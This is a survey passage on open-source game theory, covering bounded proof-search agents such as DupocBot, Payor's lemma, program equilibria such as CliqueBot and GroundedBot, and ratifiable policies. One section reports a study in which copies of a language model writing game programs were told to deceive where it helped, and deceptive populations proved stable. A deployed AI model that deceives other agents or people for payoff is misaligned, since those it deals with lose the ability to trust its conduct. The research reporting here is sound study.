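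The argument also works for agents that act randomly. Suppose an agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

The argument does not depend on the order of the search. An agent that tries every text in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof, but one that tries the proof above first would finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a sensible search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

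### A concrete proof system

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* specifies S, which Critch and colleagues did not do beyond the assumptions above. Its S is PA with two extra constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection, and an axiom that either c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, or c_C is 1 and c_D is 0. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

For this system, the assumption that proofs are easy to check becomes a theorem, though a weaker one. If φ has a proof of length n, S can prove that it does in a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n, where Critch had assumed a constant multiple of n. The weaker bound is enough because step 3 checks only a very short proof. With our choice of g, the check takes about (lg k)³² symbols, which is less than k once k is large enough. Ignoring constants, this requires k to exceed 2²⁵⁶, which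 is more symbols than any computer could read. Real proofs may be far shorter than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't establish that DupocBot cooperates with itself at any budget we could use in practice.

The proof checker Lean 4 has verified all of this. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which prove the bound on checking. Language models wrote most of the code, but that doesn't affect the validity of the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks every step and the project adds no axioms of its own. A reader still has to trust that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, express what they should.

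### Payor's lemma

Checking proofs inside the system uses so much of the search budget that it would be useful to avoid it. James Payor found a way to do this for agents of a slightly different design.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma using only two of the three facts about □ needed for Löb's theorem: (a) if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in PA, and (b) PA can combine proofs.

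1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. By (a) and (b), PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. With the assumption, PA ⊢ □x → x.
4. By (a), PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
5. With the assumption again, PA ⊢ x.

The post estimates that a proof of cooperation takes about 6 lines this way and about 18 using Löb's theorem. The shorter proof doesn't need the extra sentence χ or fact (c), the one that requires PA to check proofs inside itself. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, a large family that includes GL and many weaker systems.

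In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x is the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x expresses a kind of trustworthiness, namely that the group cooperates if it verifies that it will. If each member cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense, the lemma's assumption holds, so everyone cooperates. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, agents built on Löb's theorem make a belief in cooperation come true, whereas agents built on Payor's lemma do the same for trust.

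Payor's lemma has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem but needs a stronger assumption. DupocBot's code gives □x → x, but the lemma needs □(□x → x) → x. To get the second from the first, we would use Löb's theorem itself, □(□x → x) → □x, so the lemma gives no shortcut for DupocBot.

Löb's theorem is also still why Payor's agents are safe from exploitation. Such an agent cooperates only if PA proves □x → x, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only if it proves x, which includes the opponent's cooperation. With limited budgets this protection can fail. Suppose the box in □x → x covers only proofs of up to j characters, and the opponent is DefectBot. Then x is false and has no proof, and S can prove that no proof of x fits within j characters by checking every candidate. S can therefore prove □x → x, because the premise is false. An agent with a budget large enough for this check would cooperate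 with DefectBot, so the agent's budget and j can't be chosen independently.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look symmetric, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but their proof checker need not treat cooperation and defection symmetrically. For example, if it codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

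The concrete system S removes this obstacle because its axioms treat c_C and c_D alike. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. A sentence therefore has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if its *transpose*, the sentence with the constants swapped, has one.

To apply this to programs, we have to be careful about how a sentence names a program. If it used a plain code number, exchanging the constants would leave the name of DupocBot unchanged. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* instead builds each name from the constants themselves, so that the exchange turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot. The rest is short:

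1. CupodBot(k) is the transpose of DupocBot(k), so when each plays the other, their two searches are for transposed sentences.
2. Both searches therefore succeed or both fail, and the programs take opposite actions.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.
4. So DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

This holds for every k, whereas the results from Löb's theorem hold only for k above some threshold. But it is a result about this particular S, and a system that fixed the codes of the two actions would need a separate argument.

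Here CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither program can find a proof of the other's action within k symbols. Each program acts this way only because its own search fails.

### An agent that always defects

Critch and colleagues also consider agents that search for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". No opponent can exploit it, because whenever it cooperates, the premise is true and the opponent cooperates too. For large k, it cooperates with a copy of itself and with DupocBot.

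DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues present its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise whose answer is mutual cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* shows that this answer is wrong for large k, and that DIMCID defects against every opponent.

Let p be the statement that DIMCID defects and q the statement that its opponent defects. DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q". A short enough proof of p would give DIMCID a proof of "p or q", and it would defect, making p true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p therefore has such a proof, so DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does.

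DIMCID makes the same mistake as the five-and-ten agent, since the conditional it acts on is true only because it doesn't cooperate. The correction also settles the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID always defects, so DupocBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too.

### When a search fails but nobody can prove it in time

With a limited budget, we have to distinguish three situations:

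- φ has no proof within k symbols.
- The negation of φ has a proof within k symbols.
- S proves, within k symbols, that φ has no proof within k symbols.

The second and third each imply the first, if S proves only true sentences, but the first doesn't imply either of them. When a particular search fails, S can always prove that it does, by checking every proof up to the limit, but that proof may itself be longer than the limit.

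For some programs, any proof of what they do must be longer than the search limit. AntiBot looks for a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate and the formal system S would have proved something false. So AntiBot defects, and the sentence it was trying to prove is true. S also has no proof within k symbols that the search fails, because such a proof would show that AntiBot defects and so make the search succeed.

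A similar question arises when DupocBot(k) plays CupodTrollBot(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k). DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate as well, DupocBot needs a proof within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's k-symbol search fails. If such a proof exists, both cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a cooperating opponent.

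*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* connects such cases to a problem about the length of consistency proofs. Let Con(n) be the sentence that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, but this leaves open whether roughly n symbols are enough. If DupocBot(k) found its proof about the troll, S could prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n only slightly below k. Showing that DupocBot cooperates here would therefore also answer the open question.

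Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in the paper's main table are undecided for this reason. The paper reports them assuming that no proof of failure fits within the budget, then repeats the analysis assuming the opposite.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty with its second check, for which the unbounded version needed PA+1. The paper's bounded PrudentBot uses one system and one budget for both checks. It cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself if proofs of failure fit within the budget, and defects against both otherwise. The natural fix is to give the second check a larger budget.

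### Which programs would players choose?

The paper also covers which programs two players would choose if each had to submit one from a list of eight. The eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four others called TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other loses 1. The players may also choose at random among programs. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their own choice while the other's stays the same.

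There are 21 extreme equilibria, from which all the others can be constructed by averaging. In 16 of them both programs always cooperate, and in four both always defect. In the remaining one, the players randomise among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both programs cooperate with probability 11/18.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. The players need a program like DupocBot to deter defection. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c and DupocBot otherwise. An opponent who submits DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, an average of 3c. Cooperating gives the opponent 2, so the opponent has no reason to defect as long as c is at most 2/3, which means DupocBot's share must be at least 1/3. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot,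 so it can replace DupocBot in part of this share, but not all of it, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

The exact figures depend on the payoffs and the list of programs. The outcomes of two pairings, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on the open question about proofs of failure. If the answer is favourable to cooperation, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, but the set of fully cooperative ones stays the same.

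### Agent simulates predictor

So far a larger budget has mostly helped DupocBot, by letting it find a proof it would otherwise have missed. But in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", greater computing power can hurt the agent. Slepnev described a formal model of it in 2011, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA and prove that PA is sound.

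The predictor fills the closed box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent searches for proofs as modal UDT does, trying payoffs from 1,001,000 dollars down to 0, and takes both boxes if it finds none.

| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | one box | $1,000,000 |
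| Second version | ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is limited, so PA can prove every step of its computation, including which action it takes. ZFC proves this and also proves that PA proves nothing false, so it has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can use this to prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that either action yields 1,001,000, so it takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills the box.

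In the second version, the predictor's search is limited, and the agent can follow all of it in PA:

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that it is full, and therefore that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent looks for this proof first, finds it, and takes both boxes.
2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too. The best result the agent can then prove is 1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
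3. The agent takes both boxes either way, and ZFC has a short proof of this. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

A program that always takes one box would get 1,000,000 from the same predictor. The second agent does worse because it computes the prediction before it chooses and then treats the contents of the box as settled. The first agent can't run the predictor's search, but it can use its stronger axioms to derive how the result depends on its action.

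A commenter on the post defends the second agent, which can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. If they might be inconsistent, the prediction might be unrelated to what the agent does, and taking both boxes would be reasonable. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields a million. Shortening the agent's search wouldn't help, because this agent takes both boxes whenever it finds no proof.

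## Comparing source code and running the other program

DupocBot learns about its opponent by searching for proofs. A program can also compare the opponent's source code with its own, or run the opponent to see what it does. Both methods are easier to build than a proof search, and they deal with self-reference differently.

All three methods are used in *program games*, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee had described the idea in 1984. The game here is again the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

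### A program that cooperates only with its copies

McAfee, Tennenholtz and others found the same simple program, now usually called CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source_of_CliqueBot: return C
    return D
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The self-reference causes no trouble because CliqueBot only compares two texts, without having to work out what either does, so it always finishes. However, both players submitting DefectBot is also an equilibrium, so readable source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

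Tennenholtz showed that text comparison can support a wide range of outcomes. Each player can write a program that carries out an agreed plan if the other program's text is exactly as expected, and otherwise punishes the other player. This works for any plan that gives each player at least as much as they could get while being punished. The plan can favour one player. Suppose Ann's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and Bob's always cooperates. Ann gets 2.4 on average and Bob gets 1.2. Bob can't gain by switching programs, because Ann's program would then always defect and he would get at most 1.

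CliqueBot's weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one states the same rule in a different order, as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) discusses this with Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program equilibrium. Filan had entered a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular string of characters. This rule allows differences elsewhere in the code, but a program can include the string and defect anyway. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament did something like this.

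### Two programs that run each other

What we care about is how the opponent acts, so it seems more sensible to run it:

```
def Copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(Copycat)
```

Copycat cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. If one player had to submit Copycat first and the other could respond, the second player would do best to submit a program that cooperates. When Copycat plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the definition, but neither program ever returns anything, because each keeps running the other.

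Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a small random chance of cooperating at once. His program is the ε-grounded FairBot, or GroundedBot for short:

```
def GroundedBot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon: return C
    return opponent(GroundedBot)
```

When GroundedBot plays a copy of itself, each call has probability ε of ending the chain. The probability that the chain is still going after n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of calls is 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last call returns C and every earlier call copies that answer, so the two programs always cooperate, even if ε is small.

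We can also see this from the probabilities. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two programs cooperate. Their code gives

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

For any ε above zero, the only solution is p = q = 1. If ε is zero, the equations reduce to p = q, as with two Copycats. If the random branch returned D instead of C, the only solution would be p = q = 0 and both programs would defect. So the action returned by the random branch determines the outcome, much as FairBot's search for proofs of cooperation does.

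Randomness also helps against an opponent that runs GroundedBot and does the opposite. If GroundedBot always copied its opponent, no pair of definite actions would satisfy both definitions. With the random branch, the programs halt, and GroundedBot cooperates with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than one half for small ε.

Is it an equilibrium for both players to submit GroundedBot? Suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with GroundedBot with probability a. GroundedBot then cooperates with probability b = ε + (1 − ε)a. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the player who switched gets on average

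1 + 2b − a = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with a, and the player does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. At exactly 1/2, every choice of a gives 2, and above 1/2 the player does better by defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for any positive ε up to 1/2. The player can't get around this by writing a program that cooperates in simulations and defects in the real game, because the program receives the same input in both.

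The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Oesterheld also notes that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so GroundedBot and Copycat cooperate too.

### A repeated game inside a single game

Oesterheld compares GroundedBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. GroundedBot's random branch corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to a later one. He converts other strategies for repeated games in the same way, and proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of the originals. For example, tit for tat loses a little to an opponent that always defects, because it cooperates once, and GroundedBot likewise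 loses a little to DefectBot. With ε at 0.05, DefectBot averages 1.1 and GroundedBot 0.95.

The conversion works only for strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. It doesn't work for "win-stay, lose-switch", which also depends on its own last move, repeating it if the opponent cooperated and changing it otherwise.

GroundedBot also shares FairBot's weakness of cooperating with CooperateBot. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake. Suppose the opponent's author chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the program before it. An agent that seems to be facing CooperateBot may then be in a simulation run by a later program, which won't cooperate if the agent defects. Filan objects that most things an agent meets aren't agents. A water bottle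 does the same thing whatever we do, and an agent that treats it as a possible strategic partner will make bad choices.

Oesterheld agrees that we would like a program that exploits CooperateBot and robustly cooperates with itself. The difficulty is that we would want such a program to check what its opponent does in at least two situations, which means running the opponent at least twice.

### More players and shared randomness

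A program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise starts two simulations may never halt, because each simulation may start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that for ε below 1/2, such a program halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε is 0.1. The same problem arises in a three-player game, where each program has two others to simulate.

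One simulation is sometimes enough. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, each program can simulate one of the other two at random and copy its move. But if a program has to punish a particular player, it needs to know who defected first. Seeing one player defect in a simulation doesn't show this, because that player may have been punishing the third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program draw a "time step" at random before it runs any simulations. At step 0, it plays an opening move. At a later step T, it simulates all the programs at each earlier step and responds to the whole history of their moves. It controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive so that they draw those earlier steps. The chain of simulations is therefore at most T deep. A simulated program can't distinguish the simulation from a real run, just as a player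 in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last.

The number of simulations still grows very quickly with T, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. However, most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse results, the average running time becomes finite, provided they can choose their moves quickly once they have the history.

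Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared source of random numbers, these programs can support nearly every outcome that text comparison can, and some that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Each player must get strictly more than the others could hold them to by punishing them. The programs must also detect when another program uses private random numbers, so that they can punish it.

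Without shared random numbers, some outcomes cannot be achieved. In one example, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. The threat of a lawyer should be enough to make all three cooperate.

Now suppose that the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same across all the simulations run by either one of the other two programs. The defection then occurs in all of that program's simulations or in none, so each program detects it at most 3/4 of the time. The two programs draw their random numbers separately, so both hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages at least 10.75 if they punish with the lawyer, and about 10.66 if they punish by defecting. Both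 are more than 10, so she gains by switching.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no other design solves this, as long as the programs use one another only by running them and don't run forever as a punishment. Text comparison does support full cooperation among the pirates, so avoiding CliqueBot's fragility means losing that outcome here. But the limit doesn't affect games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. In those games, private random numbers are enough for any outcome the players can reach by randomising independently, with the same condition on punishment. The prisoner's dilemma above is such a game, since each player's payoff is 1 + 2b − a.

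Running more than one simulation can also be useful with two players. Suppose one player can keep 3 dollars or send them to another, who receives 6 and can either return 4 (the fair choice) or keep everything (the greedy one). If the sender's program runs the receiver's once and sends the money when the result is fair, a receiver that is greedy a quarter of the time averages 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 it would get by always being fair. If the sender requires a fair result in two independent runs, the same receiver averages only about 1.69. The sender can safely run the receiver twice here because a receiver that is always fair doesn't need to simulate anything.

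### Simulation compared with proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that a simulation that halts is itself a proof of what the program does. The difference between simulation and proof search matters when the programs refer to each other, because proof search can establish a general fact without following every call. FairBot can therefore cooperate with itself without the random branch that GroundedBot needs.

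Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves it for GroundedBot and DupocBot, ignoring the limit on DupocBot's search:

1. If PA proves that GroundedBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does GroundedBot, which either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot.
3. PA therefore proves that if GroundedBot's cooperation is provable, GroundedBot cooperates.
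4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that GroundedBot cooperates, and both programs do.

PrudentBot needs a small change because GroundedBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. When PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, it must accept defection with probability at least 1 − ε. With this change and a suitable ε, any two of GroundedBot, DupocBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot cooperate and are in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is fairly good evidence of robustness, although Oesterheld concedes in the interview that nobody has formally defined the intuitive idea of a robust program equilibrium.

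Simulation works better when the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas running one is easy. But simulation requires the opponent to halt, and GroundedBot has no protection against an opponent that runs forever.

The two methods also differ in the computation they require. GroundedBot is easy to program, but choosing ε means trading speed against safety. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers DefectBot's average from 1.1 to 1.02, but raises the average number of calls against a copy from 20 to 100. Filan considers these repeated calls wasteful, since a proof search makes no further calls once it has found its proof. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and return the answer without making the calls. That would reintroduce a little proof search, though only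 for a few familiar kinds of program.

### Language models as readers and authors of programs

Until recently, people wrote almost all the programs in these games and worked out the results by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could do some of this work.

They first tested whether models could read strategic code. Their benchmark, SPARC, has 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library. For each strategy, the model had to say whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check whether models relied on helpful names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and class names, and in a further version replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. They tested twelve models, including these four:

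| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The last three models reasoned step by step before answering, and o4-mini does so by default. Without this reasoning, Mistral Small scored only 40.2 per cent on the original code, worse than a coin toss. Models also made more mistakes on strategies that act at random.

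Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, a model with publicly available weights, write the programs. Two copies of the model played ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Each program received the other's source code, and each copy could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

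The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat that used only the history of play. The model still responded to its opponent between meta-rounds. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves had largely stopped using access to source code, which distinguishes a program game from an ordinary repeated game.

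Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common, to see which instructions would do best in the long run. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only honest types was stable, and so was one of only deceptive types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation compares only three types of author, and a program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit.

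In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the opponent's current program, write a program in response, and improve it step by step using the payoffs and the results of automated tests. They report that this solves several small coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. The opponent's program stays fixed while the model revises its own, so the model never has to resolve a loop in which each program's action depends on the other's.

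SPARC provides little evidence that language models can reason about self-reference, because its question involves a fixed opponent that always cooperates. Replacing names had only a small effect, which suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code. They may still recognise familiar strategies, since the library is public and the literature on the repeated prisoner's dilemma is large. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that such training data may have affected the programs Kimi K2 wrote. Tit for tat is the most familiar strategy, so its appearance is weak evidence of original reasoning.

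A better test would use programs that run each other or prove things about each other, and would change a detail that reverses the result. For example, two GroundedBots cooperate, but they defect if the random branch is changed to return D, even when that branch is very unlikely to run on any one call. A model that only recognised the program's general structure would probably give the same answer in both cases.

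## Payoffs that depend on the agent's own policy

In a program game, the opponent's action can depend on the agent's whole program, so the agent's payoff can too. A predictor who knows how likely the agent is to take each action creates the same dependence without a second program. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1976. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the traveller will go.

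*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) assigns payoffs to the Death in Damascus story. A *policy* gives each action a probability. Let p be the probability that the traveller goes to Aleppo. Death knows p but can't foresee the traveller's random choice, and independently goes to Aleppo with the same probability p. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, so going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) on average and going to Damascus is worth 10p.

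| p | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3/4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the traveller settles on one city, the other looks better. The only choice he has no reason to change is to pick each city with probability one half.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2. Bell and colleagues also consider a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5p and going to Damascus is worth 10p. These are equal when p = 2/3, so the traveller should go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In both versions, the ratifiable policy also has the highest average payoff.

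### Ratifiable policies can do badly

Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs, where the open box holds 5 and the predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability p, the probability that the agent takes only that box. Taking only the closed box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Taking both is better for every p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy yields 5, whereas always taking only the closed box yields 10.

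The gap can be much larger. In another of their examples, action 1 pays 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of action 1, and action 2 always pays 1 less. The ratifiable policy always takes action 1, which pays −24. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.5.

A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, and the opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable, the last because both actions are then worth 2/3. The agent can't choose among these policies by ratifiability alone.

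Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable, meaning that the act is best given the decision to perform it. Supporters of this requirement distinguish a decision from the act it leads to. An opponent can point to the 5 dollars in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's reasoning is stable but leaves it poorer.

The dispute resembles the one between causal and evidential decision theory. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) expresses that disagreement using a hidden state s that is connected with both the action and the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the closed box. To evaluate action a, an evidential agent uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given that action, and a causal agent uses P(s). When an agent acts repeatedly, evidential theory has two versions, one in which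 the agent treats only its next action as evidence about s and one in which it treats its whole future policy as evidence. The two versions agree for a single decision.

Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are common, because a predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high. In Newcomb's problem, with the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, taking one box has the higher expected payoff under evidential reasoning if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Their examples include employers who predict whether their employees are trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend.

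### Continuity guarantees a solution

Economists had already faced the question of existence for public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon published the opposite result. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises it with the equation p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is the outcome and R is the public's reaction. A correct public forecast is a P for which R(P) = P, and one exists if R is continuous and bounded.

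Simon wrote about election polls. Suppose some supporters of a likely winner stay at home, so that a forecast of P gives the candidate a share of 0.8 − 0.4P. A forecast of 60 per cent is wrong, because the candidate then gets 56 per cent, but a forecast of 4/7, about 57.1 per cent, comes true.

The proof is easy with one variable. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so R(P) − P can't be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of variables by showing that every continuous map from a solid ball or cube to itself has a fixed point.

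Without continuity, there may be no solution. If the candidate gets 40 per cent after any forecast of 50 or more, and 60 per cent after any lower one, no forecast is correct. A real electorate never reacts continuously, because votes come in whole numbers. But if voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, there is a forecast that is wrong by at most one vote.

We can't apply Brouwer's theorem directly to ratifiability, because an agent may have more than one best response to its own policy. In Death in Damascus, the best response jumps from Aleppo to Damascus as p rises past 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 every mixture of the two is a best response, and these mixtures fill the gap. Kakutani's theorem covers maps like this, which send each point to a convex set and have a closed graph. Bell and colleagues use it to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the payoffs, and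 any changes of state, depend continuously on the policy. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult them, fill a similar gap by randomising.

To see why their theorem needs continuity, suppose that Death goes to the city the traveller is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. If the traveller's probability p of going to Aleppo is at most 1/2, Death is in Damascus and the traveller should go to Aleppo. If p is greater than 1/2, Death is in Aleppo and he should stay in Damascus. So no policy is ratifiable, although tossing a fair coin still gives the best average payoff of 5. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by running the code many times, and such estimates vary smoothly with the policy.

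Proving that a correct forecast exists doesn't identify it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

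Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster needs neither continuity nor advance knowledge of R if the forecasts may be random. He starts from algorithms that make forecasts round by round and keep their errors balanced even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. These algorithms therefore also work when the public reacts to the forecasts. He then combines the forecasts from n rounds into one randomised forecaster, whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

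The guarantee covers only a chosen set of tests, each of which checks for a pattern in the errors. In the election with no correct forecast, a forecaster could publish 50 per cent half the time and a number just below 50 the other half. The forecasts and the results both average about 50 per cent. A test that can't distinguish the two numbers detects no error, even though each forecast is wrong by about ten percentage points.

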